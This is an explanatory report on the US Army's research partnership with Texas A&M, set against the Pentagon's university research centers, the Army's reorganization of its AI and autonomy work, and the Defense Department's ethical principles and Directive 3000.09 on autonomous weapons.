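# Texas A&amp;M's Army research partnership and US military strategy on AI and autonomy

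## What the Army funds at Texas A&amp;M, and why it is not a UARC

The Texas A&M University System has twelve public universities and eight state agencies. Since 2019 the US Army has funded research and testing there, much of it at the George H.W. Bush Combat Development Complex (BCDC), the System's defense research and test site on its RELLIS campus in Bryan, Texas. Engineers at the complex study lasers and hypersonic flight (at least five times the speed of sound). They also work on vehicles and aircraft that steer themselves and share information with one another, and this work ties the partnership to military AI.

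A University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) is a university research organization that the Pentagon has designated to maintain essential research and engineering skills under a long-term sponsor. Texas A&M does not have one. Its partnership with the Army began as a cooperative agreement, a federal award in which the agency takes a substantial part in the research, and became a contract in 2021. Neither arrangement gives the university any special status. In practice, UARC status determines whether the Army can award work without competition and on what terms the university may also work for companies.

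### How a UARC works

Several of today's UARCs grew out of research that universities did for the military during the Second World War. The Pentagon made them a formal category in 1996, according to the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*. A military organization that wants a long-term research partner first reviews whether it needs one, then runs a competition among universities and becomes the new center's primary sponsor. The under secretary of defense for research and engineering has to approve the choice, and only the under secretary can create a UARC, move it to another sponsor or close it. Any university can take Pentagon money for research without becoming a UARC.

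Each center has a list of approved core competencies, the fields in which the Pentagon relies on it, and every contract has to fit that list. The Department of Defense's *Engagement Guide* (2013), written when there were 13 centers, describes how the centers receive work. Three offices can be involved. In the guide's made-up example, the Navy is the primary sponsor and oversees the center, the Naval Sea Systems Command signs the contract, and an assessment branch sets the tasks. The contract usually leaves the amount of work open, and later task orders each provide a statement of work, a schedule and funding.

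The main privilege is that the Pentagon can award these contracts without competition, under a federal procurement statute that allows direct awards to an educational institution to maintain an essential capability there. Both the guide and the Department of Defense's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010) define UARCs partly by this sole-source income, referring to university laboratories that receive an average of more than $6 million of it a year. But the designation brings no fixed budget, so a center has to persuade military offices to send it work.

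In exchange, a university accepts restrictions on its center. The center generally may not bid against companies for development or production work that draws on skills it built with sole-source money. It needs a conflict-of-interest policy that covers both the organization's business ties and its staff's private interests. It may work for industry, but it must screen and document each job, and if it makes its capabilities available to one company, it must offer them equally to the others. These restrictions exist because the center advises the government and may see other contractors' proprietary data, which those contractors would not want a competitor's partner to see.

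Every five years the primary sponsor reviews whether the center's core competencies still match the sponsor's needs, how well the center has performed, whether its costs are reasonable and whether it has avoided conflicts of interest. A center can lose its designation, so the review matters. Rick Evans, who runs the University of Nebraska's center, told the university's regents in April 2026 that "performance sustains the designation, the designation sustains the sponsors".

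### The fifteen centers, and Howard's work on autonomy

The Pentagon's list has 15 centers, and the Army is the primary sponsor of four. The table shows that list alongside the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations to University Affiliated Research Centers, by type of R&D*, which gives the amount federal agencies committed to each center in fiscal 2024.

| Center | University | Primary sponsor on the Pentagon's list | Founded | Federal obligations, fiscal 2024 ($ million) |
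|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech Research Institute | Georgia Institute of Technology | Army | 1995 | 110.7 |
| Institute for Creative Technologies | Southern California | Army | 1999 | 95.3 |
| Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies | MIT | Army | 2002 | 72.1 |
| Institute for Collaborative Biotechnologies | California, Santa Barbara | Army | 2003 | 15.9 |
| Applied Physics Laboratory | Johns Hopkins | Navy | 1942 | 1,294.0 |
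| Applied Research Laboratory | Penn State | Navy | 1945 | 129.2 |
| Applied Research Laboratory | Texas at Austin | Navy | 1945 | 83.0 |
| Applied Research Laboratory | Hawaii | Navy | 2008 | 11.2 |
| Applied Physics Laboratory | Washington | Navy | 1943 | 5.5 |
| Space Dynamics Laboratory | Utah State | Missile Defense Agency | 1996 | 213.5 |
| Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security | Maryland | Under secretary for intelligence | 2017 | 58.3 |
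| National Strategic Research Institute | Nebraska | Strategic Command | 2012 | 41.5 |
| Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy | Howard | Air Force | 2023 | 29.0 |
| Systems Engineering Research Center | Stevens Institute of Technology | Under secretary for research and engineering | 2008 | 19.8 |
| Geophysical Detection of Nuclear Proliferation | Alaska | Deputy assistant secretary for threat reduction and arms control | 2018 | 1.9 |

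Texas A&M is not on the list. The list's sponsor information is slightly out of date, because an Air Force space acquisition office has taken over sponsorship of Utah State's laboratory (MeriTalk, *Air Force Office Takes Over SDL UARC Sponsorship*). But the number of centers has not changed. Nebraska's National Strategic Research Institute (NSRI) renewed its designation in March 2026, and NSRI (2026) counted "only 15 UARCs in the country". It gave the same number in April.

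The latest national count of UARCs, from after May 2026, is still 15. It appears in the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Expanded UAF, military partnership looks north*, which announced its center's new name, the Arctic and Homeland Defense Center, and its new alignment with the military commands that defend North America. It seems very unlikely that Texas A&M replaced another university, which would have left the total unchanged. The Bush Combat Development Complex's *Press Releases* page, which includes even visits by officials and an awards ceremony, had no headline about a designation as of September 2026.

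The Army did seek another university research center that summer. *Army Seeks Bids for $100M Manufacturing Research Center* (Jamison, 2026) describes a solicitation for an advanced manufacturing hub, open to university laboratories and university-affiliated nonprofits and worth up to $100 million over a base year and four option years. The hub's scope includes AI-driven manufacturing and robotic automation for munitions. Jamison does not call it a UARC, and winning such a contract would not by itself make a university a UARC.

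The Air Force sponsors the UARC devoted entirely to autonomy. In 2022 it began looking for a historically Black university to lead the center, which would be the first UARC with such a lead. An early Department of Defense article on the search described months of outreach to possible applicants before a selection. The department's *Howard University Will Be Lead Institution for New Research Center* (2023) reported that January that Howard, in Washington, D.C., would lead a center for "tactical autonomy" with $12 million a year for five years and a consortium of eight other universities, among them Tuskegee, Hampton and Jackson State. Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defense, said autonomous systems can, for example, spot threats to troops in real time and help crews maintain equipment more safely.

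In fiscal 2024 federal agencies obligated $29.0 million to Howard's center, well over twice the promised $12 million. Of that, $22.8 million went to experimental development and only $1.3 million to basic research. The totals do not separate the Air Force's money from other agencies', so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from new customers. Still, the growth is roughly consistent with how the arrangement should work. A sponsor pays to set up the center, and other offices can then send it work without running a competition.

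### What the Army and Texas A&M agreed

On October 2, 2019, Senator John Cornyn, General John Murray of Army Futures Command (AFC) and the System's chancellor, John Sharp, announced a cooperative agreement of up to $65 million over five years. AFC, based in Austin, was then the Army's modernization command. The award went to the Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station (TEES), the System's engineering research agency. According to TEES, the agreement was formally with the Army Research Laboratory, a component of AFC.

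On September 30, 2021, two years into the agreement's planned five, TEES moved to a contract worth up to $96.2 million, which was to carry the work through 2026. The Bush Combat Development Complex announced the change that October. *Army partners with Texas research universities to hone high-tech equipment* (Thompson, 2022), an article from AFC itself, still described the $65 million agreement as current in March 2022. The article seems to have been out of date, since the contract notice agrees with the complex's account.

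Patrick Seiber, a spokesman for the complex, explained the switch to The Battalion, the university's student newspaper, by saying that the new contract made it easier to bring in other customers. If the Air Force took an interest in some of the research, it could arrange the work with the Army and place it under the existing contract without a whole new proposal. The contract therefore gave Texas A&M some of the convenience of a UARC, but the Army still had to solicit bids, a step it could legally have skipped with a UARC. Defense Daily's *Contract Award Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station* records that the Army solicited bids over the internet and received one. The Army also agreed to cover costs without paying a fee on top, whereas UARC contracts typically include a fixed fee.

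The estimated completion date, September 28, 2026, has passed. There is no public record of what followed, and as of September 2026 the complex had not announced a successor or an extension. Some work under the contract may still be continuing, since the date in the contract notice was only an estimate.

It is also unclear which Army command is now the partner. In *Six Years, One Mission*, an August 2025 article for the complex, Williams still named AFC as the partner, and a project manager there described the Army's people as "integrated into our team". Two months later the Army deactivated AFC and gave its work to the new Transformation and Training Command (T2COM). T2COM is the obvious successor, but no headline on the complex's list of releases names it as the partner. The Army has kept using the site. In December 2025 its xTech program, which runs technology competitions, held an unmanned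 systems event there.

The Texas A&M System and the state financed most of the buildings. The 2019 plan was for a $130 million complex, with $50 million from the Texas Legislature and $80 million from the System's Board of Regents. The Bush Combat Development Complex later reported a total of $200 million, with $85 million from the System, $50 million from the legislature, and $65 million from the Army for research and equipment. By mid-2025 the System put its and the state's combined investment at $300 million.

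That money produced three main facilities:

- The Research Integration Center, the headquarters, opened in 2021. Staff there direct tests and watch the video and data as they come in, and researchers, including Army personnel, have offices and laboratories in the building.
- The Innovation Proving Ground is a 200-acre outdoor range for autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft, with instruments across the site to record how they behave. It is where most of the testing that matters for AI takes place.
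- The Ballistic, Aero-Optics and Materials range is an enclosed tube for lasers and hypersonic projectiles, two meters across, with a planned length of one kilometer. The complex first expected to finish an initial stage by spring 2023 and formally opened the range in 2025.

In August 2020 the regents approved $60.3 million for construction, according to ExecutiveGov's *Texas A&M Regents Approve $60M Funding for Combat Dev't Complex Construction*. The vehicle test track got $37.8 million and the enclosed range $22.5 million, so autonomy received the larger share of the construction money.

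### The autonomy work and who pays for it

The Army's 2021 contract covers five research areas, two of which concern autonomy. One is the coordinated maneuvering of air and ground vehicles, and the other is networks that keep autonomous vehicles in touch with each other in real time, even in bad conditions. Neither area's title mentions target selection, the central concern of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

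Some of this work began under the earlier agreement. In February 2021 the complex and the Army Research Laboratory announced RELLIS-3D, a dataset for off-road navigation. Off-road driving differs from city driving because a vehicle has no lane markings to follow and has to judge whether what is ahead is tall grass or a rock. That June the Bush Combat Development Complex and the University of Texas at Austin began joint research on the Army's autonomous systems. AFC was funding the two universities separately at the time, with UT Austin under a three-year cooperative agreement worth $25 million. Some of the AFC projects ran at UT Austin's Navy-sponsored UARC. Work on air-ground teaming was still going on at the complex in June 2026, according to Texas A&M Stories' *Bush Combat Development Complex fuels rapid defense innovation* (2026).

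A separate award from the Army Research Laboratory covers only autonomous vehicles. Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M Engineering Awarded 5-Year, Up To $24 Million Army Research Contract* (2021) described it as a proposed contract for a project called Distributed Autonomous Robotic Experiments and Simulations, or DARES. James Hubbard and Srikanth Saripalli lead the project, working with Army researchers at a robotics site at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland.

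The proving ground has a broader set of users, and a good part of the testing there has little to do with AI. According to the Texas A&M University System's *Grand Opening for National Security Innovation*, the ground had just started scheduling experiments when the System dedicated the complex in November 2022, and guests watched a Stryker armored vehicle from Fort Hood drive its test sections. Since then, visitors have brought counter-drone equipment, hybrid fuel systems and an ambulance with a ruggedized heart monitor.

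Texas, rather than the Army, pays for the best-funded autonomy project at the complex. In 2025 the Texas Legislature appropriated $59.8 million to adapt pilotless Black Hawk helicopters for fighting wildfires. The Texas A&M University System's *Texas A&M System to Lead $59.8M Autonomous Helicopter Wildfire Response Initiative* reports that the money will buy and convert up to four helicopters and pay for test facilities over two years. The autonomy software comes from the aircraft maker Sikorsky and from a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, which chose the System as its partner. The complex will test the helicopters both with nobody on board and with a single pilot who has the AI as a co-pilot. DARPA's program is meant for combat missions as well as firefighting, so the military may well learn from the results. The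 appropriation averages about $30 million a year, more than the Army's contract allowed for all five of its research areas together.

The three remaining areas in that contract are laser diagnostics, the rapid design of hypersonic vehicles, and materials for extreme environments. Here too the Army is one of several funders. In 2020 the Pentagon chose TEES to run a national university consortium on hypersonics, at $20 million a year for up to five years, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Awards Applied Hypersonics Contract to Texas A&M University*. That money does not come through the Army agreement. In 2023 the defense company Raytheon test-fired a laser weapon outdoors at the site. A UARC could also have hosted Raytheon, but it would have had to offer Raytheon's competitors the same access.

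Elsewhere in the System, the Army has made a grant explicitly for AI. In September 2026 Prairie View A&M University, a historically Black university in the System, announced $9.9 million over five years from the Army Materiel Command, which handles the Army's supply and maintenance. The university's *PVAMU awarded nearly $10 million to advance artificial intelligence for national defense* (2026) lists three research areas: AI for advanced manufacturing and 3D printing, communications, and cybersecurity. Part of the research aims to make AI work where computing power is scarce, as it often is in the field. The grant also supports two new doctoral programs and runs through July 2031. It is separate from everything at the Bush complex. At about $2 million a year it is small, though Prairie View counts it among the largest federal research grants in its history.

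### How the sums compare

The 2019 terms allowed at most $65 million over five years, or $13 million a year. In fiscal 2024, federal agencies obligated $15.9 million to the smallest of the four Army-sponsored UARCs, at Santa Barbara, and $110.7 million to the largest, at Georgia Tech. Even at the 2019 ceiling, Texas A&M would have ranked just below Santa Barbara. The 2021 contract raises the ceiling to about $19.2 million a year, which is above Santa Barbara's figure and about a sixth of Georgia Tech's.

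The Texas A&M figures are ceilings on what the Army might pay under one agreement, while the UARC figures are obligations, or money actually committed, from all federal agencies. Neither the complex's announcement nor the contract notice gives the amount the Army actually ordered. The comparison therefore overstates Texas A&M's funding by using ceilings, but also understates it by leaving out other awards, such as the hypersonics consortium. UARC status does not depend on the amount of funding in any case, since Alaska's center drew $1.9 million that year.

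The Army's share for AI and autonomy is smaller still. The Army has not published how it divides the money among the five research areas. If it were split evenly, which is only a guess, the two autonomy areas would get up to $7.7 million a year. The DARES contract could add $4.8 million, for a total of about $12.5 million. That is close to the $12 million a year that the Air Force promised Howard, and less than half of what Howard's center received in fiscal 2024.

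## How the Army organizes its work on AI and autonomy

A research contract like Texas A&M's pays for one early part of a long process. Before soldiers can use a self-driving vehicle or an AI planning program, someone in the Army has to write a requirement, a formal statement of what the equipment must do. Someone also has to fund the research, soldiers and engineers have to test the result, and an acquisition office has to buy it. For most of the partnership, Army Futures Command (AFC) did much of the work before a purchase but did not control the purchase. Several complaints about AFC concern this division of responsibility.

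### From a requirement to a purchase

Before 2018 the Army's requirements came from its Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), where, according to Military Times, they competed for attention with recruiting, training and professional education. General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, proposed a separate four-star command for modernization. The Army put it in a University of Texas building in downtown Austin, close to technology companies. Shephard Media's *US Army continues to question AI role in modernisation plans*, published days before the command's activation in August 2018, lists its six priorities:

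- long-range precision fires, meaning missiles and artillery
- next-generation combat vehicles
- future vertical lift, meaning helicopters and their successors
- the communications network
- air and missile defense
- soldier lethality

The Army treated AI and autonomy as means to those six ends, so they are not on the list. AFC worked through cross-functional teams, small groups that brought together people who write requirements, do the science, test equipment and buy it. One of the eight teams worked on simulated training. Sheftick (2019) reported in *AI Task Force taking giant leaps forward* that by October 2019 all eight had visited the Army's AI task force in Pittsburgh to look for gaps that AI might fill.

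An algorithm from UT Austin shows how university research can reach the Army's research organizations and still be some way from use in combat units. A robot vehicle's navigation system has many settings, and those that suit a road may work badly in a forest. Peter Stone's laboratory developed Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning (APPL), which keeps the existing navigation system and uses machine learning to adjust its settings to the surroundings. A later version learns from the feedback of people with no expertise in robotics. Stone's group and mechanical engineer Mitch Pryor's group then moved APPL onto vehicles at the Army Research Laboratory and the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center. UT Austin's *UT Leads Defense Research in Robotics* presents this as a successful transition, but both Army organizations do research and development, so APPL would still have needed a requirement and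 a buyer to reach a combat unit.

Soldiers have had more contact with COA-GPT, a planning tool that uses generative AI to propose and compare courses of action (COAs). According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, the Army Research Laboratory has worked on it with the Army's requirements writers for more than four years, and soldiers regularly take part in the experiments. In July 2026 the Army still called it a "scientific platform". AI has reached the Army's offices sooner than its front line. In December 2025, Heininger (2025) wrote in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that algorithms had not yet reached soldiers in foxholes.

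Purchasing is a weak point in this process. During the first Trump administration, AFC had unusual freedom to push programs forward, but a separate acquisition office did the buying. When Christine Wormuth became Army secretary in 2021, she found that the Army had left the two organizations' roles unclear, and she moved investment decisions to Army headquarters. Some critics told Military Times that this gutted the command. AFC also went nearly a year with only an acting commander. During AFC's lifetime, the Army canceled some of its most ambitious programs, including a scout helicopter and an extended-range cannon, though it is hard to say how much the divided authority contributed to either cancellation.

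General James Rainey, who took over AFC in the fall of 2022, worked with the chief of staff, General Randy George, to give new equipment directly to operational units without waiting for the full cycle of development, testing and purchase. George called this "transformation in contact" and credited AFC with getting a new command-and-control system to a division in record time. The approach probably favors companies with nearly finished products over universities, whose work is usually at an earlier stage.

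### Robotics in Austin, AI in Pittsburgh, testing in Bryan

AFC had three strategic university partners in 2019 and divided the work among them, according to an Austin American-Statesman report carried by NBC DFW. UT Austin took robotics and reliable navigation and timing, Carnegie Mellon University took AI, and Texas A&M's RELLIS campus was to become the Army's main hub for testing and evaluating new technology. General John Murray, AFC's first commander, said the available space at RELLIS had caught his interest. The campus covers about 2,000 acres and had already hosted a demonstration of an autonomous tank that year. Murray expected only six to eight Army researchers to work there permanently, and Texas A&M planned to hire up to 25 research engineers to work with them.

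The Army put its own scientists in research groups at UT Austin. Garrett Warnell of the Army Research Laboratory worked in the computer science department, where he debugged code, wrote papers with students and sat on dissertation committees. The Army also funded a Robotics Center of Excellence, which opened in 2020, and more than 150 students have worked on Army-funded projects. One team there set up a training sequence in which robots learn in a simplified virtual world, then go through a more realistic simulator, and finally drive real vehicles. This arrangement lets the Army judge the research early, before anyone has built much around it.

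The division of labor was not strict. Maruthi Akella's group at UT Austin works on how a team of air and ground vehicles can split a large task and carry on when vehicles join or drop out. Texas A&M's contract covers much the same subject, which may have helped the two universities' joint research.

### The Army AI Integration Center

Carnegie Mellon's part of the work centered on the Army AI Integration Center (AI2C), the Army's unit for developing and introducing AI. According to *Army Creating New Artificial Intelligence-Focused Occupational Specialty and Officer Field* (2025), the center grew out of an AI task force that the Army launched in 2018 under then-Secretary Mark Esper. The Army formally activated the task force on February 1, 2019, at the university's National Robotics Engineering Center, according to Maderer's *Carnegie Mellon Hosts Activation of U.S. Army AI Task Force* (2019).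 In remarks transcribed by Breaking Defense, Murray called the site an "initial hub" from which the task force would build a network of universities and companies.

The Pittsburgh office was small at first, with five Army officers, two Army employees and five university staff in October 2019. The university staff handled relations with other researchers. Nine universities had formal agreements with the task force. One of its first projects was software that recognizes military vehicles in images. The team could move quickly because the robotics center had already solved many of the problems with cameras and laser sensors. Other early projects were an application that alerts helicopter crews when maintenance is due and one that helps personnel managers match officers to jobs.

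Barnett (2023) reported in *RTC engineer participates in artificial intelligence scholars program* that AFC also chose Carnegie Mellon to lead a five-year contract for research on algorithms, autonomy and AI. ExecutiveGov put the contract's ceiling at $70 million, close to the $65 million ceiling on Texas A&M's first agreement. The Army was therefore prepared to spend about as much on AI research in Pittsburgh as on all the work in Bryan. The Army received one bid for the Carnegie Mellon contract, and the work was due to end in April 2025.

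By October 2021 the task force had become AI2C. Besides developing software, the center advised AFC's cross-functional teams on where AI could help. Park (2021), in *Army's Pittsburgh-based center accelerates development of AI applications*, wrote that one such consultation led from a concept to a working system in ten months, in time for Project Convergence 2020, AFC's large annual experiment. That is fast by Army standards, but the example is hard to judge because Park was a captain at the center and did not identify the system. The center's work with ordinary units is better documented. In March 2024 its staff flew drones and fixed software problems with cavalry soldiers in Germany during a US Army exercise for NATO allies and partners.

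Training may be the center's most lasting product. It had two main programs at Carnegie Mellon:

- **AI Scholars** earn a graduate degree in a field such as data analytics or data engineering. The first class of 20 officers and 5 Army civilians began a two-year master's program in August 2020, according to the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Welcomes Inaugural Class of AI Scholars* (2020).
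- **AI Technicians** take a shorter course in cloud computing and data science, which prepares them to build and maintain AI systems. The U.S. Army's *AFC recognizes Army AI Scholar and Technician Program graduates* gives its length as 12 months and counts 16 graduates in the second class. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Technicians* describes an eight-month program.

The Army assigned soldiers from both programs to AI2C after graduation, so the center trained much of its own workforce.

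AI2C's position in late 2026 is unclear. The last clear public account of its work seems to date from August 2025, when Joseph Welch, deputy to AFC's commanding general, said at a conference that the center and the Army Software Factory, where soldiers learn to write applications, would spread a general understanding of AI through the Army, eventually down to rifle squads (FedTech, 2025). In April 2025, the Army had invited applications for the center's fiscal 2026 technician program in the personnel message *MILPER 25-139 U.S. Army Futures Command Emerging Technology Opportunities* (2025). Fiscal 2026 began one day before AFC ended, so the Army evidently expected the training to outlast the command.

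Since then, the Army has hardly mentioned AI2C in its announcements. In December 2025 the Army created a career field for AI officers, with graduate-level training and a first selection in January 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) mentions AI2C only in the caption of a photograph from the 2024 exercise. DEFTECH's *Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (AI2C)* (2021) lists a closing date of July 31, 2026, for AI2C's call for research proposals, but that date was set years in advance and is weak evidence that anyone was still reading proposals. The Army does not appear to have announced that AI2C has closed, or which command now runs it, and it may well still be operating.

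Newer organizations have taken on related work. In March 2026 the Army launched Project ARIA, which develops AI tools with technology companies, according to the U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* (2026). In April it opened the Army Data Operations Center (ADOC), which helps units that have trouble moving or using data. DVIDS's *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge* reports that the center also aims to manage the Army's collection of AI models, called the "model garden". The center is still a pilot, which the Army extended by 12 months in November, according to Harper's *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year* (2026).

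### Why the Army ended Futures Command

On April 30, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to merge AFC with TRADOC as part of a wider overhaul that also set deadlines for AI and autonomy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals* (2026), every division was to have unmanned systems by the end of 2026, and headquarters at division level and above were to have AI-driven command and control by 2027. Hegseth also wanted fewer crewed attack helicopters, supplemented by swarms of cheap drones.

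Army leaders Driscoll and George (2025) gave a military reason for the overhaul in *Letter to the Force*. They wrote, "Autonomous systems are becoming more lethal and less expensive," and argued that the Army's own processes could not keep up. The merger was to put the design of the force, its equipment and its training under one headquarters. There was also an administrative reason. Hegseth had told the services to cut 20 percent of their three- and four-star jobs (Defense One, 2025), and merging two four-star commands removes one such job. Rainey nevertheless said the merger was "not about efficiencies as much as opportunities".

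The Army deactivated AFC and activated the Transformation and Training Command (T2COM) at the same ceremony in Austin on October 2, 2025. General David Hodne, who had run AFC's Futures and Concepts Center, became T2COM's first commander. *Transformation and Training Command activated* (Borgeson, 2025) lists three subordinate commands, one each for recruiting, training and doctrine, and future concepts. The headquarters stayed in Austin, and the Army said it would keep the Software Factory and the Army Applications Laboratory, which connects startups with the Army.

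The Futures and Concepts Command, which the Army activated at Fort Eustis, Virginia, on February 12, 2026, took over much of AFC's work. It develops concepts and requirements, runs experiments and does research. Borgeson (2026), in *U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command activated under T2COM*, puts its strength at more than 25,000 people, while Murray put all of AFC at 24,000 in 2019. If the two counts are comparable, the Army has kept an organization about the size of AFC and placed it one level lower, under a three-star general. T2COM's headquarters is still near Texas A&M, but the command that writes requirements is based in Virginia.

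John Ferrari, a retired major general at the American Enterprise Institute, said the Army built AFC on the idea that it would have acquisition authority, then never gave it that authority. In Breaking Defense's *Army sunsets Futures Command, activates Transformation, Training Command* (2025), he also called the merger partly "back to the future", since most of AFC had come out of TRADOC. On this view, admitting that the experiment had failed took courage. AFC's defenders point to its output. Milley said in 2022 that AFC had produced more successful programs in two years than the Army had in the previous four, though some of them were under way before AFC existed.

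Ferrari's point about authority seems stronger, and the merger only partly addresses it. Rainey said that Hodne would have more control over the institutional Army, which should make it easier to change training and equipment together. But Rainey did not say that T2COM would do its own buying. The merger also puts requirements writers back under the same four-star headquarters as recruiting and training, the arrangement Milley created AFC to end. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress ask how the Army will measure whether its changes work. The Army is also still reorganizing. Its Combined Arms Command has since set up a Transformation Integration Directorate, with many staff from two organizations the Army had just shut down, according to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Command establishes Transformation Integration Directorate*.

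### The autonomy drive of 2026

Within months of the Army's reorganization, the Pentagon began building its own organizations for autonomy. Writing for Defense One, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that in July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. The post belongs to the Pentagon as a whole, not to the Army.

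On September 30 Hegseth went further and announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). Combatant commands direct operations using forces from all the services, and they usually depend on the services for equipment and training. Hegseth wants this one to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army, Navy and Air Force have to equip and prepare their own forces. Creating a combatant command with these powers requires legislation.

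A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set the command up. Its chief executive is Owen West, on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology. West and the chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, issued a one-page memo on November 30. It sets these dates, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

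- **December 4, 2026:** send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- **December 31, 2026:** confer with Congress about the command's proposed powers, including the power to buy equipment.
- **January 7, 2027:** nominate a commander.
- **October 1, 2027:** reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin its work.

Congress has little time to legislate under this timetable. West and Strasiser wrote that without legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could therefore start something smaller, but delegation alone would not create a combatant command.

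The Army has a new command of its own, separate from the Pentagon's. *Army's new command plans to streamline autonomous warfare acquisition* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the Army's command is meant to simplify buying equipment for autonomous warfare. If it succeeds, it would address the part of the process that AFC never controlled. The Army also ordered the creation of autonomous units that month, according to Aviation Week's *Debrief* (2026). Defense News' *Recap* (2026) described unmanned systems dominating the displays at the Army's main annual conference, held in Washington from October 12 to 14.

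Buying more machines creates another problem, because vehicles from different companies often cannot exchange information. Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* that, for Operation Jailbreak, the Army asked defense companies to hack into one another's autonomous systems so that the machines could communicate. Texas A&M does closely related work on vehicle networks, but the Army turned to companies for this effort.

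Universities have no stated part in the new command. West and Strasiser described its mission as "integrating the Joint Force and industry" to build unmanned systems cheaply and in large numbers. Vincent's account of their memo mentions no university, and neither of Borgeson's articles on the Army's new commands gives universities a role or mentions Texas A&M. AFC, by contrast, had named its three university partners within about a year of opening. Any part for Texas A&M would more likely come through testing. The Autonomous Warfare Command would need somewhere to fly its drones, and if it had its own money, it could become a customer for the range at RELLIS. The 2021 contract was meant to make it easy to add such work, but its estimated completion date passed two days before Hegseth announced the command.

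## The Pentagon's rules on military AI and autonomous weapons

Two Pentagon policies are relevant to work like the vehicle research in Texas. The 2020 AI ethical principles apply to all of the Defense Department's AI, including software not used in weapons, while Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons that find or attack targets with some independence. Neither policy bans autonomous weapons, and both bind the department, not the universities it funds.

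### The AI ethical principles

The secretary of defense adopted the five principles in a memo of February 21, 2020. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the current public text of the directive, repeats them in full. They describe duties of the department, but each has consequences for whoever writes the software:

- Responsible: department personnel must use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for how AI is developed and used. A developer has to know who will answer for the system's behavior.
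- Equitable: the department must take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. The developer of a program that detects people, for instance, would check whether it misses some groups more often than others.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel must understand how the system works. The developer has to document its data sources and design, and use methods that other people can audit.
- Reliable: every system needs explicit, well-defined uses, and testing must cover those uses throughout its life. A navigation program that engineers had tested only on dry ground would need more tests before it drove through snow.
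- Governable: the system must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to switch it off if it misbehaves.

These are too general for an engineer to apply directly, so the Pentagon spent several years trying to turn them into procedures. In May 2021 the deputy secretary set out six tenets for what the department calls Responsible AI. A 2022 plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, then divided the work into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

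Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026. The council that discusses Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026.

GAO also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small compared with the 378 uses of AI the department counts,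 and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets have limited force: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day." The rules for weapons are somewhat firmer, because Directive 3000.09 requires any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be consistent with the five principles and the 2022 plan.

The principles still appear to be in effect in late 2026. GAO's October review treats them as current policy and describes Responsible AI as the way the department implements them. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy gave "Responsible AI" a different emphasis, calling for models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. That demand concerns suppliers' terms and has little to do with bias, documentation or an off switch. The strategy also ordered an update of the department's AI guidance,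 so the principles could change.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Garamone (2023) wrote in an official article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the directive's core was unchanged. The revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24, added a flowchart, and created a working group to advise on reviews, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

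The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, however simple or advanced the technology:

- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but a person can step in and stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets, and even time the shot.

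A "specific group" has to be a particular one, such as one formation of enemy tanks. If an operator instead sends out a weapon to destroy any tank of a certain model that it finds, the weapon is autonomous.

The directive permits such weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says so explicitly because some news reports have claimed otherwise. The directive's main requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government white paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a weapon. Human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon and can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it.

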